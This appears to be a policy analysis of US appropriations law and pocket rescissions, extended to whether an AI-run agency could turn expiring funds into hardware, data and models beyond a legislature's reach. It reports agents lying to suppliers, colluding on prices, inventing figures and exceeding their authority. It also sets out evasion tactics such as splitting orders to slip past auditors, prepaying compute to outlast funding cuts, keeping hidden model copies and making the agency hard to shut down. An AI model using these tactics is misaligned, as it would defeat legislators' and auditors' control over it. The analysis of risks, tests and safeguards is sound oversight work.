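Congress had to pass laws to cancel the IRS's uncommitted money, but a president can stop uncommitted money without a new law by using a pocket rescission. The president proposes cancelling the money so late that it expires before the end of the 45 days Congress has to consider the proposal. For money that expires on 30 September, a proposal made from mid-August onwards can work this way. An even earlier proposal can work if Congress takes a longer recess, because those days do not count towards the 45.

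At the end of August 2025 President Trump proposed to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. About $3.2 billion of it was for development projects, and most of the rest was for peacekeeping and international organisations. A district judge ordered the administration to spend money that Congress had provided. On 26 September, four days before the funds were due to expire, the Supreme Court suspended his order by six votes to three. It thought the government had probably shown that the Impoundment Control Act barred the aid groups from suing. The Court did not decide whether the withholding was legal, but the programmes lost the money anyway. A proposal in September 2026 to cancel $810 million gave Congress only five days to act.

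GAO objects that a president who withholds the money until it expires makes it impossible to obey the act's command to release it. The administration answers that the duty to release the money arises only after the 45 days. The act's wording gives this answer reasonable support, because Congress expressly barred deferrals, which only delay spending, from lasting beyond the end of the fiscal year but wrote no such limit for rescission proposals.

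GAO still has the better reading. On the administration's view, a president could cancel any expiring balance by proposing the cancellation shortly before the money expires, and Congress would have had little reason to require its own approval. But GAO has no quick way to enforce its reading. The act allows the Comptroller General to sue for the release of money only after notifying Congress and waiting 25 days of continuous session, and money proposed for cancellation on 25 September would expire before then.

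Pocket rescissions give agencies a reason to commit money sooner, because the president can withhold only uncommitted money. Suppose an agency can spend $12 million in June on equipment worth $9 million to it, or wait until September, when better plans would let it get the full $12 million in value. If the chance that the president withholds the money is more than one in four, the agency does better to buy in June, because waiting is worth less than $9 million on average. Agencies that keep a reserve for emergencies, as many sensible ones do, take the greatest risk.

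Committing money early gives it only limited protection. The White House budget office releases appropriations to agencies in portions and can attach conditions, so it can slow an agency it distrusts long before August. Agency heads are usually the president's own appointees and may not want to protect the money. Early commitment also does not guarantee that the money will be used. EPA met its deadline for committing the climate grants, but the money was frozen five months later. Commitment did give the climate lenders a claim that judges were still considering after 20 months, whereas the aid money was gone in about a month without any court settling whether that was legal.

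No-year money would protect an agency better against pocket rescissions, because it has no expiry date for a president to wait for. Pocket rescissions therefore strengthen the case for a kind of funding that GAO has long advised Congress to use sparingly. Conversion can also serve the legislature when a president would rather let money lapse, because an agency that signs contracts in June may then be carrying out what Congress voted for.

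| Form held | Who tried to recover it | Means used | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate grants in accounts at Citibank, about $16bn in dispute | EPA under a new president | Freeze and termination, later supported by the repeal | Most of the money frozen, but not returned to EPA | Almost 21 months from the termination notice to 3 December 2026, and continuing |
| EPA's unobligated money for the climate fund, about $19m | Congress | Rescission | Cancelled | None once the law passed |
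| Funding for Natcast, up to $7.4bn | Commerce Department under a new president | Challenge to the body's legality | Department took control of the programme | About seven months after the long-term agreement |
| IRS money for future years, almost $80bn | Congress | Three rescissions | About $42bn cancelled | 10 to 31 months after the original law |
| IRS staff | The president's administration | Paid resignations and dismissals | Workforce down 26 percent | About half a year |
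| Super Collider, about $2bn spent | Congress | Refusal of construction money | Project stopped; almost none of the $2bn recovered | 16 months after the first House vote to end it |
| Uncommitted foreign aid, $4.9bn | The president | Pocket rescission | Withheld past its expiry date | About one month |
| Uncommitted money in September 2026, $810m | The president | Pocket rescission | Expired without a vote | Five days |

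## What tests and government use show about AI systems managing money

People made the spending decisions in all of these disputes, and no public agency is known to be run by AI. The evidence on how such an agency would behave comes from governments that use AI to help with buying and from experiments in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) run small businesses.

Whether AI systems can manage complex spending, whether they tend to acquire resources beyond their task, and whether they would do so against a legislature's wishes are separate questions. The ability to manage spending would matter on its own, because an agency's human leaders could use a capable, obedient system to convert expiring money into lasting assets.

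### Albania's minister for tenders

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a virtual assistant, Diella, minister for public procurement. Diella had begun by helping citizens obtain documents on a government website. Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, but his government gave no details of human oversight.

Rama has also described a much smaller role for Diella. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* also reported that Diella would not have sole charge of procurement.

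A year after the appointment, the government was still announcing when AI would enter the procurement process. The Media and Information Agency's notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* set a target of autumn the following year. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported the same minister as saying that it would start that autumn. The government has since presented a central purchasing body that will plan and run tenders for ministries. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every step, but people will still make the decisions. In November, 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella there.

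It also matters who builds such a system. In Albania, prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that created Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of bid-rigging. An official could try to favour a supplier through the criteria the software applies.

Even the role Rama first announced would have let Diella choose only suppliers, not decide whether a ministry with money left in December should stock up on goods, sign a long contract or let the money expire.

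### Contract review in the United States

In the best-known American case, an engineer on President Trump's cost-cutting team wrote an AI tool in 2025 to find Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. ProPublica reported that June that the tool had flagged more than 2,000. It read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and sometimes invented the contract's value. It listed roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. Officials made the final decisions, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts.

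One person spending half an hour on each of 2,000 contracts would need about six months to review them all. Under a short deadline, officials would have to rely on the tool's summaries for most of the contracts, and the errors were in those summaries.

US law still requires a person to sign contracts and certify payments. Only a contracting officer appointed in writing by the agency can sign a contract for the government, and the official who certifies a payment can be personally liable if it is improper. An agency could meet both requirements and still be AI-run in the sense used here if these officials approved whatever the system gave them.

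In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memorandums on AI, one covering how agencies use it and the other how they buy it. The first requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" systems, assess their effects and keep suitable human oversight. A system counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, their safety or their access to important government services. Software that recommended which servers to buy in September might not qualify. The second memorandum directs agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier and to protect their rights over government data. Neither changes the time limits on appropriations, so an AI-assisted order must still meet the bona fide needs rule.

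### How well agents run a small business

The AI company Anthropic has run the longest-documented experiment in which an AI manages a real shop. In early 2025 it put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator and some baskets of goods. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while staff of the testing company Andon Labs restocked the shop and secretly acted as its wholesaler.

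Claudius lost money. Its largest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also announced the end of its discount codes, then brought them back within days. Anthropic thought better tools and instructions would fix many of these faults.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and more tools, in which weeks with losses largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, which helped less. This agent refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. An agency that used one copy of a model to check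 another copy's purchases could expect a similar weakness.

Claudius could not pay for anything itself and had to ask a person first. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later tested a version of the shop that began with $1,000. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. A PlayStation is a lasting asset, but the agent bought it because the people around it were trying to get things from it. Officials or suppliers could put similar pressure on an agency's system in September.

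Simulations allow longer tests with newer models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by e-mail, moves goods from storage to the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and the run ends early if the model misses the fee more than ten days in a row.

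| Model | Average balance after one year | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; considered collusion about 30 times but never took part |

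These figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). They show that current models can keep a budget in order through thousands of steps, unlike Grok 4.3, whose balance averaged $35. But according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, so even Astra reached only about a quarter of that.

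Results with real money are worse. In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). None earned anything. One sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, and the testers cancelled those invoices. Another was idle for more than 40 hours straight. The models spent about $360 on purchases, and the computing needed to run them cost about $2,800. An AI-run agency would also have to pay for computing, and a legislature could refuse to fund that computing.

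In December, Andon Labs published a larger trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, with three newer models. Each model started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 before processing costs (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Three days is very little time to build a business, so this result is better evidence of how the agents started than of how they would manage a budget over a year.

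AI agents also make mistakes with routine payments. In one task from ShellBench, a November 2026 test of everyday office and household work, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3 percent of attempts, according to UA.News' *Agenci AI nie wykonali ponad jednej trzeciej prób codziennych zadań*. GPT-6 Astra, which scored best, succeeded on all three identical attempts for fewer than half of the test's tasks. An agency that pays thousands of bills a month would need to catch such errors before its certifying officers became liable for them.

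Some companies already trust agents to manage more than a vending machine. *No employees and prototypes within days* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes two Helsinki-based founders as saying that an agent was coordinating a laboratory build with a budget of roughly $500,000, including buying the instruments and instructing the contractors. These purchases are much closer to those a public agency would make than stocking a fridge with drinks, although the account is the founders' own and the laboratory was not yet finished. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Andon Labs' vending project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

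The results partly support the claim that AI systems can manage money competently. They can plan purchases, compare suppliers and track a balance for a long time, and they're improving quickly, but they also make mistakes that a junior buyer would avoid. Converting expiring money into lasting assets may be easier than running a profitable business because the agency doesn't need customers. It has to find goods that meet a real need, order them before the money expires and record its reasons.

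### Taking more than the task required

The clearest example of an agent going beyond its task comes from a competitive version of Vending-Bench, in which several models run vending machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 had one machine to manage, but it also began selling wholesale to its rivals and planned to install a second machine, according to Inc. Russia. It offered the rivals discounts if they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused.

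The instructions explain much of this apparent tendency to acquire resources. Andon Labs told the models that it would judge them only on their bank balance. A second machine was a way to raise that balance, so the test cannot distinguish a general tendency to acquire from a strong pursuit of the stated goal. The models also knew they were in a simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that the result does not prove the model would behave the same way in a live business. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson has answered this kind of objection by saying that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and nobody has shown that current models do.

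Other agents took less money than they could have. In the December trial, GPT-6.2 Astra ended with more than $4,500 of its $5,000. It spent about $65 per business on advertising, made no sales and had the smallest losses, because an agent scored on profit does best by spending little when it expects to lose money. The agent kept money it already had and made no effort to get more, though an official might still call this hoarding. If the money were an annual appropriation, the same caution would let most of it lapse.

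The agents' spending therefore seems to depend on the score they are given and the people they deal with. If officials rewarded a system for using its full budget, or for how much equipment it still had the next year, it might well convert expiring money into lasting assets even if it had no tendency of its own to acquire things. A badly chosen target could thus give an AI system the motive that Migué and Bélanger's officials already have, which is to increase their discretionary surplus.

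The lies to suppliers also matter because similar lies could mislead auditors. In one run Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, multiplied them by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged these lower amounts for months. Auditors rely heavily on an agency's own estimates, as GAO did with the Capitol's masks and tests. A system that invented such estimates could make an unnecessary purchase look necessary, and its numbers might be detailed and consistent enough to pass an audit. Andon Labs has seen models invent prices in a bargaining game, but not needs in a government record. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score without lying.

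The agents also tried to exceed their authority in clumsier ways. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security officer, although it had no power to hire anyone. Claudius and its chief executive also agreed to lock in a January price for 400 pounds of onions, a deal that a 1958 US law forbids. Both agents were trying to solve a problem they had been given, and neither had checked what it was allowed to do. An agency's AI system would make the same kind of mistake if it signed a three-year contract without authority for multi-year contracts.

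Developers also disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which agents went beyond what they were authorised to do, but these mainly involved access to computer systems rather than spending a budget.

### What agents do when someone says no

No experiment described here included a legislature or any other funder that wanted its money back. The closest evidence is how agents responded to correction. Claudius dropped its plan to hire when a colleague pointed out that it lacked permission, and the chief executive cancelled the onion deal after learning of the law. Both complied at once, but little was at stake, and nobody had asked them to shut down the shop.

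In the competitive vending games, the models could complain about each other to a fictional management, which accepted the complaints but never intervened. The games therefore show how models behave under weak supervision, which is relevant to an agency that Congress reviews once a year, but not what a model does after an overseer gives a clear order.

Anthropic wrote in its account of the first shop that more intelligent and autonomous AIs "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight". The experiment did not test this prediction. The argument is that money and equipment are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them whatever its goal is. By the same reasoning, a system that pursues a programme's goals has a reason to protect the programme's assets from a legislature that wants to end the programme. The argument does not apply if the system's goal includes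 respect for the legislature's decisions, because keeping the assets would then defeat that goal.

### A test with money that expires

Vending-Bench 2 creates nearly the opposite incentive to an expiring appropriation. Money in the bank at the end of the simulated year counts in full, while unsold stock counts for nothing. An agency on 30 September has a reason to buy stock, because it can keep the stock into October but is about to lose the use of its unspent money. A high score shows that a model can work towards a deadline, but not what it would do with money it was about to lose.

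In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language models shared resources such as a fish stock. Each month the models decided how much to catch, and the remaining fish then multiplied. Most groups caught so much that the stock collapsed, and even the best model kept its resource going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Those models are now more than two years old, and later ones may do better. Their situation also differed from that of an agency whose funds expire at the end of September, because the models would have had more fish to catch later if they had waited.

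A test that resembled an appropriation would need money that expires at year-end, things to buy that last, and a legislature with stated wishes. It could use the numbers from the earlier example, in which an agency with $10 million and a one-in-five chance of renewal values equipment at 10.8 and services at 10.

The testers would then vary only the reason why the budget might end:

| Reason the budget might end | Worth of services to the legislature | Worth of equipment to the legislature | Choice of an agent that follows the legislature | Choice of an agent that protects its programme |
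|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, although most members want the work to continue | 10 | 10.8 | Equipment | Equipment |
| A decision that the work should stop | 10 | 4.4 | Services | Equipment |

An agent that bought equipment in both cases would be putting its programme ahead of the legislature's decision. One that switched to services in the second case would be following that decision, even though it had shown in the first that it understood the value of lasting assets. The testers could repeat the test in the last week of the year, when services are worth only 3 to the agency. If the legislature meant to stop the work and valued the unspent money at 10, an agent that followed its wishes would let the money lapse.

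Another version would let the agent carry unspent money into the next year. If it then bought less equipment, the expiry date had been causing some of the purchases. The testers could also let the agent place a vague order with a purchasing fund, as defence offices did with GovWorks, to see whether it would park money unlawfully when the accounts were unlikely to reveal it. After the year ended, the simulated legislature could order the agent to list and return everything it held. An agent that had bought equipment for good reasons would have no need to leave anything off the list.

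The instructions would need careful wording. An agent told to maximise the programme's output over ten years would buy the equipment only to follow its instructions, so the test would measure the effect of the testers' wording. It would be better to tell the agent to run the programme within the law, without mentioning survival. Human budget officials should take the same test, since many of them might also buy the equipment.

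Models may detect such a test and behave better than they would when running an agency. Testers could partly check for this by giving an AI agent real control over a small expiring budget, such as a university department's equipment money in the last month of its financial year, with a person approving each payment.

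## Whether computing hardware, data and infrastructure would escape a legislature

An AI-run agency could outlast a legislature's refusal to fund it only if it held assets that the legislature could not easily reach. The most likely ones are processors, prepaid computing capacity, buildings with power, data and trained models. The five means of recovery work very differently on each, because some of these assets need constant spending while others can be stored on a disk.

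| Asset, after the agency has paid | Rescission | Deobligation or termination | Order to sell or transfer | Ban on use | Refusal of running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips and servers | No effect | No effect | Works, though the price may be low | Works; inspectors can check the machines | Works, unless the agency has other income |
| Prepaid cloud capacity | No effect | Recovers whatever refund the contract allows | Works only if the contract permits a transfer | Works; the supplier can close the account | No effect until the prepaid term ends |
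| Buildings and power connections | No effect | Can stop unfinished work | Works | Works | Stops activity, but the building keeps most of its value |
| Datasets | No effect | Can end licences and updates | Reaches only copies that someone can find | Hard to check | Little effect, because storage is cheap |
| Trained models | No effect | Can end access to a supplier's model | Reaches only copies that someone can find | Hard to check | Little effect on storage, some on use |

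When an agency rents cloud capacity, the supplier owns the processors, so Congress has no machines to seize. Smith (2026) reported in *NOAA Migrates Weather Supercomputing System to Google Cloud* that the US weather agency is moving its main forecasting models to Google and is due to finish in 2027. After that, Congress could stop paying for the service but could not give the computers to another agency.

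The building is the longest-lasting part of a data centre. Accountants write off its shell over about 20 years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *AI’s Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026), so it can house several generations of chips. The agency could probably also sell the building, because power is scarce. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power in August 2026 but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

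But a building is hard to hide, and agencies generally need specific authority to build one. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that above-ground work on the new White House ballroom could not continue without Congress's approval (Treisman 2026, *Another court blocks White House ballroom work*). That dispute did not involve expiring money, but it shows that a court can stop construction already under way.

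### How long chips keep their value

Companies that own AI chips disagree about how long the chips last. The big cloud companies spread the cost over roughly five or six years. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, according to Deep Quarry, while Meta lengthened its own from four years to five and a half. The National Law Review reported that the investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is more realistic. Fortune (2026) similarly described the argument that a chip's economic life ends when its revenue no longer covers its purchase, running and financing costs.

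Rentals and resale prices in 2026 suggest that chips have longer useful lives. CoreWeave has rented out Nvidia's A100 chips, launched in 2020, on a contract that runs into 2029. The chief executive of Amazon's cloud business says it has never retired an A100 server, according to ServerNews' *AWS*. In September 2026 the data company Silicon Data put the resale value of Nvidia's newer B200 at 158 percent of its launch price, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*.

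Much of this evidence comes from companies that own chips, invest in them or sell data about them, and it reflects a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September 2026. Six months earlier, most observers had expected rents to fall steeply. Rents for the B200 and the older H100 did fall about 23 percent in the first quarter before recovering, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026).

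CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) gives the best reasons to expect another fall. There are few buyers for used chips compared with the number of new chips Nvidia sells each year. Each generation also does more work per unit of electricity, so where power is limited, an old chip can become too expensive to run even if it still works. This second reason is weaker in older data centres, many of which can supply only about 20 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's newest racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts, so old chips in those data centres do not take up space that better ones could use.

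Five years is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but a legislature can't count on a good price when it orders a sale. The US government auctioned the Cheyenne supercomputer for about $480,000, Data Center Dynamics reported. Cheyenne's original price is unknown, but its predecessor was expected to cost $25 million to $35 million. About 1 percent of Cheyenne's nodes had failed within six months, and its cooling system leaked, according to Tom's Hardware. The sale also excluded its 32 petabytes of storage.

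### Forty million dollars of servers

Suppose an agency spends $40 million of expiring money on servers, and the purchase meets the bona fide needs rule. The servers will stay useful for five years and cost $6 million a year to run, including power, space, repairs and staff.

The estimate of running costs may be a little low. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research computers at universities. Its 2019 call for proposals, *Advanced Computing Systems & Services*, allowed up to 20 percent of the purchase price a year for operations and user support, which would be $8 million a year on $40 million. NSF paid these costs through a separate supplement, so it could in principle buy a machine and later decline to fund its operation.

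If Congress funds the servers for all five years, the service costs $70 million, or $14 million a year. Once the agency owns them, each further year costs only $6 million, so Congress may keep a service it would not have bought, as with the five-year laboratory contract.

If Congress refuses to fund the servers, they stop running. Even when switched off, they lose about a fifth of their useful life each year because newer chips outperform them.

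| Years of refused running costs | Useful life left | Value on a five-year schedule | Value if chips last only three years | Running costs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 years | $32m | $26.7m | $6m |
| Two | 3 years | $24m | $13.3m | $12m |
| Three | 2 years | $16m | $0 | $18m |

If Congress refused to fund the machines for two years, a new majority could still get three years of service from them for $18 million in running costs, plus the cost of hiring people who know them. Refusal would therefore suspend the capability, but Congress would have to order a sale to end it. The $24 million in the table is only a guess at what a sale would raise.

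The agency could also delay the effect of the first refusal by almost a year. If the servers were running before 30 September, it could spend part of the $40 million on a 12-month operating contract starting that day.

### Prepaid capacity and a dataset

The limits on advance payment and on service beyond 12 months would stop most civilian agencies from spending the $40 million on prepaid use of processors. If Congress lifted both limits and a supplier charged $16 million a year for similar capacity, including power and staff, the $40 million would buy two and a half years of use.

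Congress could not interrupt this service by refusing to fund running costs, because the agency has already paid for the electricity and repairs. After one year, the agency would still have $24 million of capacity. Congress could ban its use, but the government would lose the money spent on the unused hours unless the contract provided for a refund. A supplier might agree to a refund during a shortage, because it could rent the processors to someone else, but it would have a strong incentive to keep the money during a glut.

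TecnoAndroid reported that suppliers now demand three-year commitments from start-ups that once reserved computing capacity for one year, with 30 to 40 percent paid in advance. If agencies face the same terms, they will have a reason to ask for the power to make long commitments and pay in advance, which would weaken Congress's control over spending.

Suppose the agency buys a dataset for $40 million and stores it for $100,000 a year. Data such as geological surveys might lose 10 percent of its value each year, while business addresses or prices might lose half.

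| Years of refused running costs | Prepaid capacity left | Dataset that ages slowly | Dataset that ages quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $24m | $36m | $20m |
| Two | $8m | $32.4m | $10m |
| Three | $0 | $29.2m | $5m |

The dataset that loses value slowly still has nearly three quarters of its value after three years, and another office with spare storage could keep it at almost no cost. Congress could do more damage to the one that loses value quickly by refusing to pay for updates.

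A trained model costs just as little to store but needs processors to run. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that running a freely downloadable model on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens (short pieces of text). Ten billion tokens, or several billion words, would cost at most $3,500. Ornn, which sells data on chip prices, assumed that the chips were never idle. If they were idle nine tenths of the time, the cost would be at most about $35,000, which an office could pay from almost any budget. So even if the legislature refused the $6 million for the agency's own servers, the agency might still be able to use a model it had saved.

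### Recalling machines and recalling copies

A legislature can probably take back a server more easily than a file, because a server is in one place, while anyone with access can copy data or a model in hours. Two recent US disputes support this, with some qualifications.

In February 2026 NSF announced that it would take the NCAR-Wyoming Supercomputing Center away from its operator, a consortium of universities that also runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). *Federal judge hears request to halt ‘stewardship’ transfer of NCAR supercomputer* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reported that the transfer covered operations and maintenance but not research. The consortium sued, and on 1 June a federal judge blocked the transfer, largely because NSF had given no real reason for it. NSF could not move the machine to another operator even though its location and operator were publicly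 known. Pampuro, in *Judge keeps control of supercomputer with Colorado climate lab*, reported that the centre had lost eight specialist staff by the time of the ruling.

The obstacle was a rule that agencies must explain their decisions. Congress does not have to justify its laws in the same way, so it could probably have ordered the transfer. The case mostly shows that an executive agency acting alone can struggle to recall even visible hardware, and that skilled staff may leave before anyone moves the machine.

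In March 2025, members of DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting team, at the Social Security Administration shared data through an outside company's server, which agency officials did not know until a later review. In a January 2026 court filing, the government admitted that the agency could not determine what the team had shared or whether the data was still on the server, according to FedScoop's *DOGE likely violated order on Social Security data, court filing shows*.

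*DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (Luhby and Sneed, 2026) also described a whistleblower's claim that the DOGE team had put a copy of more than 300 million people's records in a poorly secured cloud account, which the agency denied. *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* (FedScoop, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a campaign group was still asking a court to make the agency release its messages with DOGE about the handling of personal data. The agency could not say what data it would have to recall, unlike in the supercomputer dispute, which was about who should run a known machine.

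However, the comparison depends on who holds the asset. If an agency uses a model through a supplier's website and never has the file, the supplier can end the agency's access at once, which is easier than collecting servers. A copied dataset may be of limited use if the agency has to cite a lawful source for every decision based on it. A large model needs many processors for further training, so Congress can slow its development by taking the hardware. A finished model, or a dataset that goes out of date slowly, is hardest to recover when the agency holds it itself, because the agency might return one copy and still have another.

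### What an AI-run agency would add

A human-run agency could also buy computing hardware, data and infrastructure. An AI-run agency might be better at it because it could check every balance every day. If it kept a list of useful purchases for each office, it could spend many small balances that would otherwise expire.

The agency could also spend the $40 million on 4,000 orders of $10,000 each instead of a few large purchases. Rules forbid an agency to split one need into several orders to avoid competition, but orders from different offices for disks, processors and licences would look unrelated. An auditor who checked 100 of them would see 2.5 percent of the spending and might find every order reasonable, even if the total was not.

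If many agencies used the same system, they might all do this in the same week. Twenty agencies with $12 million each would bring $240 million to a market where suppliers may have sold their capacity months ahead. The agencies might also place orders with one another, as defence offices did with GovWorks. But their similar conduct would make them easier to audit, since an auditor who found the pattern in one agency would know what to look for in the others.

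If a legislature refused to fund running costs, the agency's most direct way around the refusal would be to sell services. Suppose the $40 million had bought 1,000 H100 chips at $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. Actual H100 rentals cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting out 250 of the chips around the clock would bring in about $6 million a year, enough to run all 1,000. Title 31 normally requires an agency to pay such income into the Treasury, so the agency could fund itself this way only if Congress had let it keep the money. Several revolving funds have that permission.

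An AI-run agency could also prepay for most of its labor, which a human-run agency cannot do. Money that expires at the end of September cannot pay October's salaries, but it can generally buy up to 12 months of computing, enough to run the AI systems that do most of the agency's work. If Congress then refused to fund the next year, a human-run agency would lose its workforce almost at once, while the AI systems could keep working for most of the year. Congress could still order the agency to terminate the computing contract, but it would have to pass a new law to do so.

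There are strong reasons to think such an agency would fail while its assets are still money. The Treasury controls its accounts, so it has no bank balance of its own to hide, and it still needs certifying and contracting officers to approve its payments and orders. GAO and the inspectors general can later ask why the agency needed each item. They might learn more from an AI system than from a person, because its instructions and working notes may record why it bought something, although the notes may not give the real reason.

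Congress can also abolish the agency, give its property to another body and order suppliers to close its accounts. Abolishing the agency requires a law, but refusing to fund its running costs does not. A 12-month processing contract, or permission to keep rental income, reduces the agency's need for new funding, so Congress has to rely more on measures it can take only when it is united.

Under present US law, an AI-run agency could probably delay the effect of a refusal by about a year and keep copies of its data and models for longer. It would struggle to run large amounts of hardware for several years against Congress's wishes, unless Congress had already given it an income.

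### If AI systems also certify and audit

These limits on money depend heavily on people who have something to lose. Personal liability would do little to deter software, and an official who approves thousands of AI-prepared bills a day cannot examine them closely. If AI systems also certified the payments and audited the purchases, those checks would be less reliable the more the systems made the same mistakes.

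Suppose that 100 of the agency's orders are improper and that the certifying and auditing systems can each catch half of them. If the systems fail for unrelated reasons, 25 improper orders get past both. If they are copies of one model and miss the same orders, 50 get past and the second check adds nothing. In Anthropic's shop experiment, a supervising agent shared the blind spots of the agent it supervised, which suggests that shared failures are a real risk.

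AI auditors could still be very useful. One could compare every order with what the agency later received and add up the small orders, which might have exposed the parked orders at GovWorks within months. For this to work, the legislature would need to choose the auditing system itself, from a different developer than the agency's, and regularly test it with false orders it should catch. The legislature should also keep humans in control of the Treasury's payment system, so that the software could not move money on its own if all of it shared an error or deception.

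### An agency too useful to switch off

Being useful might protect an AI-run agency better than anything it buys. The supercomputing centre in Wyoming serves researchers at more than 575 universities and institutions. The judge who blocked its transfer found that the public had a compelling interest in its continued operation, according to Colorado Politics' *Judge blocks federal retaliation against Boulder climate agency* (2026). The national weather agency uses the centre to run some of its models, according to Freedman's *Trump admin is pulling supercomputers out of key weather and climate research* (2026).

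But no one had proposed switching the machine off, and the order bound NSF, not Congress. A legislature has the same legal power to close a useful agency as a useless one, though closing a useful one is politically harder. If stopping the $40 million servers saved $6 million a year but caused $50 million in disruption from delayed benefits or missed storm warnings, most legislators would keep them running.

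Often that would be the right decision, because a service the public values should be hard to close carelessly. It becomes a problem when closure would be disruptive because the service has no substitute, rather than because it is valuable. If another body could take over within three months, most of the $50 million might disappear, and Congress would be free to judge whether the agency was worth keeping. An agency that never wrote instructions for a successor, or that stored its data in a form only its own models could read, would be safer from closure without being more useful.

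A legislature can guard against this by requiring a yearly rehearsal in which other staff run an essential service without the agency's systems. The rehearsals would cost money and might interrupt the service for a few days. They would also have to begin early, because after ten years there might be no one left who knew how to do the work.

### Safeguards and their costs

A public register of computing capacity and data would be a sensible start, because Congress cannot recover assets it doesn't know about. It would list each agency's chips and their location, its prepaid computing hours, its datasets and models, and every authorised copy. It should add up small orders, because otherwise the 4,000 purchases in the earlier example would fall below any reporting limit. Publishing a list of sensitive databases and their locations would also help thieves, so some entries would have to go to a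 committee in confidence. The register would still miss copies that nobody reported, as happened at Social Security.

If a separate custodian owned an AI-run agency's servers, Congress could tell it to switch them off without the agency's cooperation. NSF has begun something similar for a national AI research service, where two universities will jointly operate the new operations centre (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The agency would, however, have to pay the custodian's overheads and wait longer for repairs. The custodian could also become hard to remove. In Wyoming the operator went to court, so a custody agreement should state in advance how it ends.

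Limited carry-over reduces an agency's motive to rush its spending but doesn't restrict the assets it can buy. If an agency with a $100 million budget and $12 million unspent could keep 5 percent of its budget for one more year, it would no longer have to spend $5 million by the end of September to avoid losing it. That money would stay uncommitted in the Treasury's accounts, where Congress could rescind it. But the other $7 million would still expire, and officials in the United Kingdom rush their spending even though they can carry money over. Congress would also lose some control over the size of the next year's programme. The Justice Department's better year-end projects make carry-over a promising safeguard, but they aren't enough evidence to rely on it alone.

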